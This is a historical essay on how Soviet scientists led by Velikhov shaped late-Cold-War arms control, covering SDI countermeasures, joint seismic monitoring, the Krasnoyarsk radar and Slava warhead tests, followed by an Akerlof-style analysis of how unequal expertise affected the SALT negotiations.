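Velikhov (1935–2024) trained at Moscow State University and the Kurchatov Institute. At 30 he set up a research installation outside Moscow that soon employed several hundred people, and in 1978 he became a vice-president of the Academy of Sciences, according to *An appreciation* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025), an obituary by four scientists who knew him well. He succeeded Lev Artsimovich as head of the Soviet fusion programme and Mikhail Millionshchikov as the Academy's vice-president for applied physics and mathematics (Frank von Hippel, Physics Today, 1989). Both men had argued with the Americans about missile defence in December 1967.

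Velikhov had also developed high-powered lasers, which brought him into weapons policy. Around 1980 he took part in a Central Committee review of a plan to put interceptors into orbit to attack American missiles in flight. The reviewers rejected it as too costly and too vulnerable. Soviet engineers had also tried during the 1970s to build lasers that could destroy warheads. Podvig notes in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* that this programme ended in 1978 without reaching the performance it needed. Velikhov therefore knew the weak points of a defence in space before Reagan proposed one.

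Velikhov got to know American thinking through the US National Academy of Sciences, which had recently set up a Committee on International Security and Arms Control. Several of its members, including Richard Garwin and Wolfgang Panofsky, had advised the US government on nuclear weapons. The committee first met with a Soviet group, led by Nikolai Inozemtsev of IMEMO, in June 1981, and Velikhov became the Soviet chairman in 1982. In other meetings, he and Garwin discussed cutting each country's arsenal to 2,000 warheads and then to 1,000, when the Soviet Union had about 30,000 and the United States about 20,000.

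These contacts seem to have influenced policy early on. At the start of 1983, Velikhov and Garwin discussed banning anti-satellite weapons. That August, the Soviet government stopped testing such weapons and proposed a treaty at the United Nations. Von Hippel wrote that the draft owed a good deal to a model treaty by Garwin and another American physicist, Kurt Gottfried. Podvig also regards the Soviet initiative as partly a reaction to scientists' efforts, though it continued earlier Soviet attempts to ban weapons in space.

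The Americans had little idea at the time how much their conversations mattered. In *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control*, von Hippel (2021) recalls of the Soviet scientists, "we hoped they were influential but we didn't know."

### The Committee of Soviet Scientists

On 23 March 1983 President Reagan called on American scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, studied ways of shooting down Soviet missiles, including from space. Velikhov responded by organising the Committee of Soviet Scientists for Peace and Against the Nuclear Threat within the Academy. Roald Sagdeev, the director of the Academy's Space Research Institute, was his deputy and later succeeded him as chairman.

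Velikhov told von Hippel that he wanted to educate a new generation of Soviet scientists, including himself, about arms control. He also wanted to reopen the argument of the 1960s with the roles reversed, so that Soviet scientists would try to convince Washington, through American scientists, that missile defence would do more harm than good. In 1967 Alexei Kosygin had been shocked to hear Robert McNamara say that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones. By the mid-1980s this cost difference was the main Soviet technical argument against SDI. The Soviet leadership had also adopted the rest of McNamara's case. It first responded to Reagan's speech by accusing the United States of trying to prevent Soviet retaliation after an American first strike.

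A group of Soviet academicians wrote an open letter asking American scientists whether they had changed their minds about missile defence. Only the Federation of American Scientists, chaired by von Hippel, replied directly. It wanted the ABM Treaty strengthened. In November 1983 its leaders flew to Moscow and then to Tbilisi for talks. The Soviet scientists' committee also met Americans who favoured SDI, including the physicist Edward Teller, which surprised some of its American friends.

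Andrei Kokoshin, who headed the division of military and political affairs at ISKAN, led the committee's main study with Velikhov and Sagdeev. Drafts were circulating in Moscow in 1983, and the study came out as a book in Russian and English in 1986. Physicists and an institute analyst were now working on the same problem, a chance the two groups had rarely had in the 1960s. The researchers did not need the General Staff's files because the weapons they were studying were American. They took their descriptions of SDI from publications such as *Aviation Week and Space Technology* and worked out the rest with rough physics calculations. They depended on American sources, as Anatoly Dobrynin did, but could check what they read in a way he could not.

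No one in the Soviet Union had openly published a technical discussion of future weapons before. The government ignored letters from angry citizens demanding that it prosecute the committee's members for revealing how the country would defeat Star Wars.

### Why countermeasures looked cheap

A missile is easiest to stop during its first few minutes of flight, because its engine makes it bright and it still carries all its warheads and decoys. Once it has released them, the defence has to pick out the warheads from many other objects. Much of SDI therefore depended on hitting missiles early, and Soviet scientists looked for ways to make that harder. Physics Today's *The strategic offense initiative* lists fast-burning engines, spinning missiles and decoys among their suggestions.

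Round, illustrative figures show how the first two would work. If a laser in orbit needs five seconds to destroy a missile whose engine burns for 180 seconds, it can destroy 36 missiles before the engines stop. A new engine that burns out in 60 seconds reduces this to 12. If the missile also spins, the beam heats its whole circumference instead of one side, so each part of the skin gets about a third as much heat. The laser then needs 15 seconds for each missile and can destroy only four. Destroying 1,400 missiles, roughly the number of Soviet land-based launchers in 1978, would take 39 lasers within range at the start of the attack without these changes and 350 with them. The whole fleet would have to be several times larger, because most satellites in low orbit are over other parts of the Earth at any given moment.

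The attacker can also target the satellites. The Soviet general Anureyev described space mines, which are explosive satellites, and clouds of metal balls on a collision course with SDI's components. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Officer Details Ways to Defeat SDI*, he said a one-ounce ball travelling at ten miles per second could pierce six inches of steel. Two objects in opposite low orbits approach each other at about that speed, and the ball would carry almost as much energy as a kilogram of TNT.

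Estimates of the savings varied widely. Some Soviet officials said countermeasures would cost 1 or 2 per cent as much as SDI, while Velikhov told reporters in December 1985 only that Soviet responses would be twice as cost-effective. Both estimates were meant to discourage the Americans. An internal Soviet estimate deserves more trust, though it compared only Soviet programmes with one another. It put the cost of a set of anti-satellite projects at about 5 per cent of the cost of one large Soviet missile defence programme and less than 1 per cent of the cost of another.

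According to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026), Sagdeev led several studies that recommended relying on cheap countermeasures instead of copying SDI. The Soviets called this approach an asymmetric response. The committee also argued that a space-based defence would give both sides an incentive to strike first. In 1969 Donald Brennan and his critics could not settle whether defences would cost more than the missiles needed to defeat them. The committee had a well-reasoned answer to that question for defences in space, but not for every kind of defence.

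### What the weapons designers wanted

Velikhov also advised the government in secret. The Military-Industrial Commission set up another group under him that included scientists and people from the armed forces and the defence industry. The group concluded that even prototypes of laser or particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. Podvig, who used the papers of a Central Committee adviser on the defence industry, thinks the group's report almost certainly agreed with the public studies.

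The designers went ahead anyway, and SDI gave them a good argument for projects they already had. In July 1985, four months after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power, the government approved two large packages of these projects. Two years later it approved two more programmes that followed the opposite strategy.

| Programme | Approved | Ministry in charge | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-20 | July 1985 | Radio Industry | Ground-based missile defences, including those around Moscow |
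| SK-1000 | July 1985 | General Machine Building | Defences in space and weapons against satellites |
| Protivodeystviye ("Counteraction") | August 1987 | General Machine Building | Missiles able to get through an American defence |
| Kontseptsiya-R | 1987 | Radio Industry | Cheaper weapons against American satellites |

Podvig found that concern about strategic stability had essentially no effect on the 1985 decision, because the defence industry did not normally consider it. Scientific advice may even have helped the designers, since the internal reports that doubted SDI also called for further research on beam weapons.

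That December, Velikhov and Sagdeev held a press conference with Georgy Arbatov and a general from the General Staff. When a reporter asked whether the Soviet Union would try to match SDI, Velikhov replied, "We are not getting involved in any adventures" of that kind, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Promise Stiff Response to ‘Star Wars’*. His reply was misleading, though perhaps not quite false, because the July decision funded research and development but did not commit the government to deploying anything.

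Policy changed over the next two years. In March 1986 Gorbachev suggested to his advisers that "we shouldn't be so afraid of SDI", but at Reykjavik that October he still refused deep cuts unless the Americans limited SDI. Two days after the summit, the Politburo asked the military and the defence industry to speed up work on countermeasures. The Defence Council received the results in July 1987.

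Meanwhile, the Soviet project to put a laser weapon in space was becoming an embarrassment. The designers had orders to fly a mock-up, Skif-DM, to track targets and test part of the laser's exhaust system. In February 1987 officials cancelled every experiment that might look like a weapons test, and the Politburo approved the launch only at the last moment. The spacecraft failed to reach orbit on 15 May because of a software error, and by September work on its successor had stopped. At the Washington summit that December, the Soviet side effectively dropped its objections to SDI.

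Von Hippel wrote in 1989 that the committee had a negligible direct effect on the American debate but helped persuade Gorbachev to choose an asymmetric response. He worked closely with the people involved, so he may have given them too much credit. Good arguments were apparently not enough, since the committee had drafted its case by 1983 and the government still approved the designers' programme in 1985. In Podvig's account, leaders who disliked that programme had no practical alternative until the arms control talks gained momentum and the ministries worked out detailed countermeasures. By then the government could change course without depriving the designers of work, because the same ministries ran the old and new programmes. The committee probably mattered most because it gave Gorbachev a respectable technical case for something he increasingly wanted to do for other reasons.

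Andrei Sakharov also argued that the Soviet Union should stop making arms reductions depend on SDI. The Politburo had exiled him to Gorky, but Velikhov's plans for an international forum in Moscow put pressure on the Politburo to let him return. At the forum, in February 1987, Sakharov said that a defence in space would be another Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army bypassed in 1940. Velikhov and Sagdeev had already told Gorbachev much the same, but von Hippel and colleagues believe that hearing the argument in public, with no effective rebuttal, helped change the Politburo's mind. Sagdeev later said that Americans had oversold SDI and that the Soviet side had taken it too seriously.

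### The seismic stations of 1986

Velikhov's other projects challenged military secrecy directly by letting foreigners examine Soviet sites. Most accounts come from the Americans who took part and remember the projects fondly, but few people dispute the measurements.

The first project supported a ban on nuclear tests. The 1963 treaty had not banned underground tests because the two governments could not agree on inspections. American opponents of a wider ban claimed that the Soviet Union could reduce a bomb's seismic signal by a factor of 300 by exploding the bomb in a huge cavern, a version of the muffling that Thomas Schelling recalled from the 1950s. On 6 August 1985 Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests and invited the United States to do the same, but Reagan was not interested.

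That autumn, at a conference in Copenhagen, Velikhov told von Hippel that the Soviet Union might let an outside group set up seismometers near its main test site. Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, was developing a similar plan, but he nearly gave up when he learned that the Soviet Foreign Ministry would not accept it. In April 1986 von Hippel joined a delegation of parliamentarians who visited the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze. They exchanged polite statements, and von Hippel could not tell whether they had achieved anything. He then suggested going to see Velikhov, whose first question was, "Do you have any good ideas?" By the end of the meeting, they had agreed to hold a workshop in Moscow the following month.

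At the workshop Cochran proposed jointly operated seismic stations around the main test sites in both countries. Velikhov sought government approval over a weekend and signed an agreement on behalf of the Academy, and the NRDC agreed to raise the American share of the money. On 9 July 1986 American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan to set up three stations within about 200 kilometres of the Semipalatinsk test site. Some Politburo members strongly opposed opening the country before the Americans had done anything similar, but by the time they could have stopped the project, the seismologists were already taking measurements.

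The permanent instruments were in boreholes 100 metres deep, away from noise at the surface, and they recorded higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally use. A Norwegian recording from September 1979 illustrates the advantage of higher frequencies. It shows a distant earthquake between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz, and a sharp peak between 3.2 and 5.2 hertz from a Soviet nuclear test of only half a kiloton, about a thirtieth the size of the Hiroshima bomb.

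The stations had no Soviet tests to detect in 1986 because the moratorium was still in force. The seismologists measured how well the local rock carried vibrations and later used chemical explosions to calibrate the results. Their data would help in designing a monitoring network but did not prove that such a network would detect every hidden test. The project also showed that the Soviet government would accept foreign monitors on its territory, more than a year before it agreed to inspections under the INF Treaty.

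In August Representative Edward Markey displayed the first seismogram in the House of Representatives, which then voted to halt American tests above one kiloton for a year if the Soviet Union continued its own halt. Supporters needed six more years to get a test moratorium through the Senate. President George H. W. Bush signed it into law in October 1992, along with a requirement to negotiate a complete ban. The resulting treaty opened for signature in 1996 but is still not in force, partly because the United States has not ratified it. The stations helped revive support in Congress, but they do not explain the whole outcome, because the Soviet Union no longer existed by 1992.

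### The Krasnoyarsk radar in 1987

The following year Velikhov and the NRDC invited three members of the House, with some of their staff and two journalists, to one of the seismic stations. Velikhov then took them to a large radar that the Soviet Union was building near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The American government had complained that the radar violated the ABM Treaty, which allowed early-warning radars only at the edge of a country, facing outwards. A radar that watches the sky over the interior could be more useful for guiding interceptors.

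The visitors could see that the building lacked the protection against nearby nuclear explosions that a radar for directing a missile defence battle would need. They could also infer the wavelength from the spacing of the receiving elements, which in this kind of radar are usually about half a wavelength apart. The wavelength was too long for directing a battle. The visitors concluded that the radar was for early warning, as the Soviet government said.

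This weakened the more alarming American suspicion, that the Soviet Union was preparing a nationwide missile defence. But the radar still violated the treaty, which prohibited an early-warning radar in that position. Two years later Shevardnadze admitted the violation, and the Soviet government began to tear the radar down. Satellites had shown where the radar was and which way it faced, but the Americans had to get much closer to learn what it was for.

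### The Black Sea experiment of 1989

Soviet negotiators wanted limits on American cruise missiles at sea, which could reach Moscow from the waters around Europe. The Americans replied that nobody could tell a nuclear-armed cruise missile from a conventional one without intrusive inspections. In 1988 Velikhov and Cochran agreed to test this claim on a real warhead.

Yuli Khariton, who had directed the design of the first Soviet atomic bomb, objected, but Gorbachev supported the plan. On 5 July 1989, Velikhov got the missile cruiser *Slava* for one day off Yalta, with a nuclear-armed cruise missile in one of its launchers. A helicopter carried a neutron detector built by the Kurchatov Institute. Warhead plutonium contains a little plutonium-240, some of whose atoms split spontaneously and release neutrons. Von Hippel and colleagues report that the detector picked up these neutrons from up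 to 70 metres away. Soviet and American scientists on the ship also measured the warhead's gamma rays, whose energies reveal uranium and plutonium.

The experiment showed that at least one kind of warhead could be detected from outside the ship, but not that a navy could be prevented from hiding warheads. The *Slava*'s owners wanted the detector to work, whereas a navy trying to hide its warheads could add shielding or store them deeper in the ship. Detection also becomes much harder with distance, since at 140 metres the same detector would receive at most a quarter of the neutrons it received at 70. Even so, the American negotiators had been too pessimistic about what detectors could do. Soviet physicists later revealed that they had already flown their system over American ships carrying nuclear weapons.

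Immediately afterwards Velikhov took an American group to Ozersk, a closed city in the Urals, to show that the Soviet Union was beginning to shut down the reactors that made plutonium for its weapons. The visit began a process that led to a 1994 agreement to end this production. The group also visited Sary Shagan, a missile defence test site where the Pentagon said the Soviet Union was secretly working on its own version of SDI. They found only low-powered lasers. The operators said they had not even managed to detect a reflection from a satellite carrying a special reflector.

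Sagdeev and von Hippel had set up a joint study group in 1987, two years before the *Slava* test, to work out how inspectors could detect warheads and verify their dismantling. The group published a method in 1990. The US Department of Energy did not dispute the method but doubted its value, because nobody knew how many warheads the Soviet Union had. Steve Fetter, an American member of the group, found a way to narrow that uncertainty. Neutrons in a reactor gradually change trace elements in its graphite, so a sample can show roughly how much plutonium the reactor has produced. An American laboratory confirmed that this works, but no arms control agreement has used it.

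### The institutes and the military under Gorbachev

Velikhov spoke for the physicists. He had accompanied Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984 and became one of his close advisers. The institutes gained influence when people who had led them moved closer to Gorbachev. Aleksandr Yakovlev, IMEMO's director since 1983, moved to a powerful post in the Central Committee. Yevgeny Primakov accompanied Gorbachev to the Geneva summit in November 1985, took over IMEMO the next month and was a key adviser by the end of 1986.

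IMEMO mostly contributed broad ideas about foreign policy, for example on whether capitalist countries were bound to be militaristic. The political scientist Jeffrey Checkel found that it had little technical expertise and had long avoided working with groups that studied security. Alexei Arbatov, Georgy's son, wanted to bring more of that expertise into the institute, and in 1988 he argued in its journal with a senior colleague about how to study security. ISKAN was stronger on military questions, largely because of Kokoshin, who became a Russian deputy defence minister in 1992.

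Gorbachev also gave civilian advisers a larger role and allowed public criticism of the armed forces, according to *Gorbachev and the Military*, an American assessment from October 1987. He created an arms control section in the Central Committee's International Department to check the military's advice. According to the assessment, a senior military expert on arms control headed the section, so it still depended on an officer's knowledge. After a young West German landed a Cessna beside Red Square in May 1987, Gorbachev replaced the defence minister with Dmitri Yazov, who owed him the job.

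Civilians then turned to the size and purpose of the army. At the Moscow forum of February 1987, West European researchers argued that both alliances should first give up weapons suited to attack, such as tanks. At the Soviet government's invitation, von Hippel and three of these researchers later explained the idea in a letter to Gorbachev. At the end of 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would withdraw 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe, about half of those stationed there. Von Hippel thought the researchers had probably helped provide the reasoning, but Gorbachev also had an obvious economic motive.

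Many officers resented this interference. By 1990 they were arguing with civilians over the military budget, the pace of withdrawals from Europe and what a defensive army should look like. *Is Soviet Defense Policy Becoming Civilianized?* (Lambeth, 1990) described a significant erosion of the Defence Ministry's and the General Staff's monopoly on policy, but it was still unclear whether civilians had gained lasting authority or only a chance to compete for it. The defence industry could also still prevail over the Foreign Ministry, which tried several times in 1989 and 1990 to cancel an anti-satellite weapon that it considered harmful to the negotiations. The industry resisted, and the weapon entered service in April 1991.

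### Why experts suddenly had influence

Checkel traces many of the ideas in Gorbachev's foreign policy to work at IMEMO in the 1960s under Inozemtsev, when Soviet institutions kept such ideas from the leadership. He argues that new ideas have the best chance when leaders face a problem their existing policy cannot solve, which creates a "policy window", and a "policy entrepreneur" is in a position to offer a different policy. Under Gorbachev the foreign policy crisis was worse than in the 1960s, and the new leader was looking for answers.

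This helps to explain why G. Gerasimov's argument against nuclear superiority had little effect in 1966, while similar arguments did much better twenty years later. It explains less about the timing within the 1980s. Gorbachev was already in power, and Velikhov was already advising him, when the government approved the designers' answer to SDI in July 1985. The new leader may have created an opportunity to change policy, but the weapons designers were the first to use it.

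Evangelista puts more weight on how the state was organised. Outsiders in a centralised state have few ways to reach decision-makers, but if they do, the state can act on their advice quickly. They can easily find someone to listen in a decentralised state, but have to persuade many more people before anything happens. In the seismic project, for example, American scientists were working in Kazakhstan less than two months after the Moscow workshop, while the Soviet seismologists had to wait two years before the NRDC could bring them to Nevada.

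Bad advice could be adopted just as quickly, so a centralised state did not necessarily make wise decisions. Velikhov's access was also largely personal. Cochran had made no progress with the Foreign Ministry, and the project went ahead because Velikhov, the vice-president of the Academy, liked it and knew Gorbachev.

Evangelista's theory also predicts that if the Soviet state became more open but less centralised, outside experts would find it easier to make their case but harder to get results. *The paradox of state strength* (1995) reports that these experts had considerable success on nuclear testing and missile defence earlier in the 1980s, and that this change occurred after 1989. The Foreign Ministry's failure to stop the anti-satellite weapon fits the pattern, although diplomats, not foreign scientists, were trying to stop it.

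A conversation in October 1991 is harder to fit into this account. At a workshop in Washington, the MIT physicist Thomas Neff suggested to Viktor Mikhailov, the Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy, that his country could dilute uranium from unwanted warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. The Soviet Union collapsed two months later, but between 1993 and 2013 Russia diluted 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium from about 20,000 warheads. The diluted uranium supplied about half the fuel for American nuclear power stations. Mikhailov was well placed to act on Neff's suggestion because he soon became Russia's minister of atomic energy, and the sales brought in about $17 billion when the Russian state badly needed money.

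## How unequal expertise can block or distort an agreement

Viktor Mikhailov could judge Thomas Neff's uranium proposal himself because his ministry dealt in uranium and he could see what a sale would bring in. Soviet diplomats at SALT rarely had such knowledge, and often could not tell whether an American proposal was a good deal or a trap. The officers who could tell had their own reasons to call it a trap. Such a gap in expertise can prevent an agreement, or produce one that is lopsided or vague, or that one side later regrets.

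### Refusing an offer that would have been fair

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) shows how hidden quality can stop a trade that would benefit everyone. In its example, the quality of used cars runs evenly from 0 to 2, and only the owners know how good their cars are. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so every car ought to change hands. But at a price of 1, only owners of cars with a quality below 1 will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5 and are worth an average of 0.75 to a buyer, who will not pay 1 for one. Lowering the price makes owners of the better remaining cars withdraw them, which lowers the average quality too, so no cars are sold at any price.

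A treaty has one buyer and one seller, but the same kind of doubt can prevent it. In the following illustration, all the numbers are invented. A government with few experts receives a proposal from a better-informed rival. A fair proposal would be worth +4 to it. A trap, which looks the same but favours the rival, would be worth −8, and refusing is worth 0. If *p* is the chance that the proposal is fair, accepting is worth

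4*p* − 8(1 − *p*) = 12*p* − 8

on average, so the government should accept only if *p* is at least 2/3. If it puts the chance at 0.6, it expects to lose 0.8 by accepting, and it refuses. It does so even though the proposal is probably fair and a fair agreement would have benefited both sides.

Now suppose the government has experts who catch a quarter of the traps and never mistake a fair offer for a trap. Of 100 such proposals, 60 are fair and 40 are traps. The experts catch 10 traps and pass the other 90 proposals. A proposal that passes therefore has a 60 in 90 chance of being fair, or 2/3, which is just high enough for the government to accept. Its experts are still much weaker than the rival's, who know which proposals are traps because they wrote them. The government needed only enough expertise to reach the threshold for accepting, which was far less than it would have needed to match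 the rival.

The threshold depends on how suspicious the government was to begin with.

| Chance of fairness before the check | Share of traps the experts must catch |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 67% |
| 0.2 | 88% |

This is a problem for arms control, because bitter rivals need it most and also start with the least trust. A government also benefits from having more experts than the minimum. Experts who catch a quarter of the traps only bring its average gain up to zero, while experts who catch half would raise it to 0.8 per proposal, and experts who catch all of them would raise it to 2.4.

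Refusals can also make later offers worse. In Akerlof's market, owners of good cars stop offering them for sale, and he counts the lost honest business as a cost of dishonesty. If a third of the fair proposals were no longer made because nobody accepted them, 40 would remain alongside the 40 traps, and the experts would have to catch half the traps instead of a quarter.

The SALT negotiations include no clear case of a fair offer that failed only because Moscow could not check it. The closest case is the Soviet refusal of Jimmy Carter's proposed deep cuts in March 1977, but Anatoly Dobrynin blamed that mostly on politics. According to Savranskaya and Welch, he told the Musgrove conference that Moscow had not taken so harsh a position at the start of a new administration in ten or twelve years. The quarrel also made Soviet leaders doubt that the proposal was serious. In the illustration's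 terms, the quarrel had lowered *p*, so the Soviet side would have needed better experts than before to accept the same offer.

### When the rival adapts or leaders distrust their experts

So far the rival has kept offering the same mix of fair deals and traps. A clever rival would find out what the experts can spot and design traps they would miss. If the experts can count launchers but know nothing about how much a missile can lift, the next trap will involve bigger missiles. All 40 traps would then pass the check, and the chance that a deal with a clean report is fair would be back at 0.6.

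Experts can also deter traps. Suppose the rival gains 3 from a fair agreement and 5 from a successful trap, and the experts catch a quarter of traps. A trap then gains the rival 3.75 on average, minus a quarter of whatever the rival loses when caught. If that loss is greater than 3, perhaps because of lost trust or a public scandal, the rival does better to be fair every time. But the experts have to keep checking, or traps will become worthwhile again.

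An honest rival has a reason to prove that its offer is fair. Lecture notes from MIT describe a "full disclosure principle" that is roughly the inverse of Akerlof's result. If owners can prove the quality of their cars, those with the best ones will do so. Buyers will then think less of the remaining cars, so the owners of the next best have to prove their quality too, until buyers suspect any owner who offers no proof. But the buyer has to understand the proof, and a diplomat who has never heard of throw weight learns little from a table of it. The receiving side therefore still needs experts, even when the other side discloses.

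Leaders also have to believe their experts. If they think there is an even chance that the experts will approve any agreement because they want one, they can expect the check to catch only an eighth of the traps. A clean report then raises their estimate of the chance that the agreement is fair to 63 per cent, which is too low. The experts would have to catch half the traps to make up for the leaders' doubt.

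Experts who object too readily cause trouble as well. If they wrongly reject a fifth of fair offers, they must catch 40 per cent of traps before their approval is reliable enough to act on. If they reject fair offers and traps at the same rate, their advice is worthless however much they know. The Politburo had this problem with the General Staff, because an arms limit might upset the Staff's war plans. A second group of experts with different interests would probably have helped the Politburo more than better-informed generals.

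### Whose agenda and whose definitions

The better-informed side may decide what an agreement covers. Dobrynin felt this at the time. According to the transcript held by the National Security Archive, using American names for Soviet weapons gradually and "subconsciously" led him to think that the Americans knew more. He also resented the agenda that the Carter administration brought to Moscow in 1977, and asked at Musgrove why the Soviet side should have had to accept it.

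A borrowed name does little harm in itself, since both sides use "Backfire" for the same bomber. Definitions matter more because they determine which weapons a limit covers. During SALT I, the Soviet side wanted a definition of "strategic" weapons that included American aircraft based in Europe but excluded the Soviet Union's own forces in the region.

William Van Cleave, the former adviser to the American delegation, complained to the U.S. Senate that the Americans had adopted the Soviet terms for discussing these aircraft. He called this "semantic infiltration", a phrase he took from the strategist Fred Iklé. The Soviets had fewer strategists, but they were setting the vocabulary on this subject, mainly by repeating their terms. Strategic theory is more useful for seeing a definition's disadvantages than for getting the other side to accept it.

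### Terms that stay vague

Negotiators who are not allowed to discuss a weapon cannot define it. According to Van Cleave, the Soviet delegation avoided details, especially numbers, through most of SALT I. The most damaging result was the lack of a definition of a "heavy" missile, though Moscow may well have left the term undefined on purpose. That possibility makes vagueness especially awkward for the other side, which cannot tell whether the negotiators don't know the details, aren't allowed to give them or are hiding something.

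The same delegations could be very precise about missile defence. *The Purposes of Arms Control* describes how the ABM Treaty limited the power and antenna size of search radars and how each side could test anti-aircraft missiles. The Soviet delegation had radar specialists, and by then Moscow wanted such limits. To be this precise, delegates seem to have needed both technical knowledge and a government willing to let them use it.

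Gaps in a treaty tend to help whichever side can exploit them later. The ABM Treaty banned the testing and deployment of "exotic" defences but allowed research on them. American officials who hoped to build better defences had wanted that freedom, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration pushed at the treaty's limits to pursue SDI.

### Regret after signing

A government that signs an agreement it does not understand could plausibly repudiate it once it understands the terms, but SALT provides no clear Soviet example. The best-documented regret was on the American side and began before the signing.

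In April 1970 the United States proposed limiting each country to one or two missile defence bases, and the Soviet side immediately accepted in principle. Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, and his deputy, David Packard, had supported strict limits because they thought Congress would not pay for more bases. A Senate debate that summer suggested that it might, at least for bases that protected missile silos. In 1971 the Defense Department demanded four American bases for every Soviet one. The delegations argued over this for most of a year. The Americans retreated to two for one, while the Soviets held out for equal numbers, as first proposed, and finally got them. Laird and Packard understood missile defence well, but they had misjudged what Congress would pay for.

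Officials in the Defense Department and on Henry Kissinger's staff also insisted on a clause that let either country leave the treaty if its "supreme interests" were at stake. Soviet negotiators thought it unnecessary. In 2001 the United States gave notice that it would withdraw under that clause. More experts on the weaker side would not remove the danger of withdrawal, because a government can understand a treaty completely and still decide later to leave it.

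### Van Cleave's case against the analysts

Van Cleave thought American expertise had done the United States more harm than good in SALT. He taught international relations at the University of Southern California and had worked in Laird's office from 1969 to 1971. On 25 July 1972, two months after the Moscow summit, he testified before two Senate committees. The National Institute for Public Policy (2022) republished his morning testimony.

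His complaint began with the preparations. In 1969 American agencies studied packages of limits so intricate that changing one important part made the rest unworkable. The agencies bargained their way to a package they could all accept, then presented it to the Soviets as nearly a final position, which left little to trade. The Americans expected to persuade the Soviets through analysis, as in a seminar, but the Soviets would not join in. The result, he told the senators, was "less a dialogue about such matters than a U.S. monologue". He compared negotiating with Moscow to playing a slot machine, which sometimes pays out but cannot be reasoned with.

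He also accused the Americans of mirror-imaging, or assuming that the other side thinks as they do. They judged every proposed limit by whether it would preserve their capacity for assured destruction, and assumed Moscow wanted the same kind of stability. American forecasters kept predicting that the Soviet build-up would stop at about the level that was sufficient under American theory.

By his figures, the United States had about 1,700 missile launchers in late 1969 and the Soviet Union 1,200 or 1,300. By May 1971 the Soviet Union had about 2,000 in service or under construction, while the American total had not changed. A freeze now confirmed a Soviet lead, though earlier it would have preserved an American one. Nixon had also made it obvious that the Americans were in a hurry by twice saying in public that there would be an agreement within a certain period.

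Van Cleave was right that Moscow had not simply adopted American theory, though some officials talked as if it had. According to the Heritage Foundation's *SALT I Revisited*, a critic's account, administration spokesmen in 1972 presented the accords as a sign of a deeper understanding between the two powers.

But much of his evidence also fits a less flattering view of the Soviet side. He took its repetition as proof of a guiding strategy. Dobrynin later said, with some exaggeration, "We just repeated the same answers to the same questions." The generals may well have had a strategy that they did not share with Dobrynin. Still, a diplomat with strict instructions and no data can look like a patient, skilled negotiator to the other side.

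Van Cleave himself told the senators that the Soviet delegates were on a "much tighter rein" than the Americans. He also described small technical meetings after August 1970 at which the Soviets asked the questions and the Americans answered them. The Soviet delegates may have been collecting intelligence, but they may also have been learning the subject. If they were learning, the monologue resulted partly from the expertise gap, and a real dialogue would have required Soviet delegates who knew more and had permission to say it.

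American leaders were also more intent on gaining an advantage than Van Cleave suggested. In May 1969 Kissinger told Nixon that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best", and Laird and Packard wanted far more than an edge in missile defence. The historian John Maurer, using newly opened archives, argues that a central purpose of SALT for American leaders was to steer the competition towards areas where the United States was stronger. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, adds that both superpowers used arms control to contain threats to their joint dominance, such as the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries. *Salt I* (1978), Raymond Garthoff's evaluation of the talks he had taken part in, notes that dialogue was not a central aim for Nixon or Kissinger. Van Cleave worked among the analysts and left government before the final bargaining, so he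 may have mistaken the analysts' discussions for the whole of American policy.

The analysts did not cause the change in the balance either, since the Soviet Union was building launchers and the United States was not. Van Cleave replied that the Soviet build-up was slowing anyway, so the accords had stopped very little. But his own reading of Pentagon forecasts implied that the Soviet Union would have 66 to 69 missile submarines five years later. The agreement allowed 62, which was a small restraint but not a defeat for the United States.

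He wanted a clear national strategy, open examination of assumptions about Soviet aims, and better-qualified people on Kissinger's staff, so his remedies don't support a case against expertise either. The Americans knew a great deal about missiles and deterrence but not enough about what Soviet leaders wanted, and they could not have learned that from more theory.

His complaint does show that a government can have excellent experts and still negotiate badly. The United States had more specialists who understood the danger of MIRVs than any other country, but its government kept the weapons. Garthoff thought SALT I was a substantial achievement on balance, but that its main failure was not seriously limiting offensive weapons, above all by banning MIRVs while that was still possible. *The Nixon Administration, the MIRV-Mistake, and the SALT Negotiations* goes further and concludes that the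 agreement spurred the arms race.

### What can stand in for expertise

Akerlof pointed out that buyers who cannot judge quality often manage anyway. A guarantee puts the risk on the seller, a brand name lets customers punish a bad product by not buying the brand again, and a licence certifies a doctor's skill to patients who cannot test it. Arms control has rough equivalents of all three, though elections weaken the equivalent of a brand name. A government that expects to negotiate again has a reason to be fair, but its successor may not feel bound by its bargains, as Soviet leaders found when Carter set aside the Vladivostok framework.

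Verification protects a government against cheating. In the illustration, if at least 10 of the 40 traps depend on secret violations that inspectors would be sure to prevent, the chance that the treaty is fair reaches 2/3, and the government can accept it without any strategists. But inspectors cannot help if the trap is in the treaty's terms, because the rival can come out ahead without breaking them.

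Simple limits are easier to understand and to check. Some American officials wanted to ban missile defences completely, partly because a ban on testing as well as deployment would have made secret cheating almost impossible. Their opponents agreed that limited testing would be harder to police, but wanted to keep the option of building a defence later. The treaty was therefore complicated at least partly because the better-informed side wanted to keep that option.

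The limits on offensive weapons were simpler, and Van Cleave remarked how little they resembled the complicated packages of 1969 and 1970. That simplicity meant leaving out MIRVs, warheads and, as the U.S. Department of Defense's official history notes, the modernisation of existing weapons. Diplomats can count launchers without technical training, but they need experts to recognise that launchers may be the wrong thing to count.

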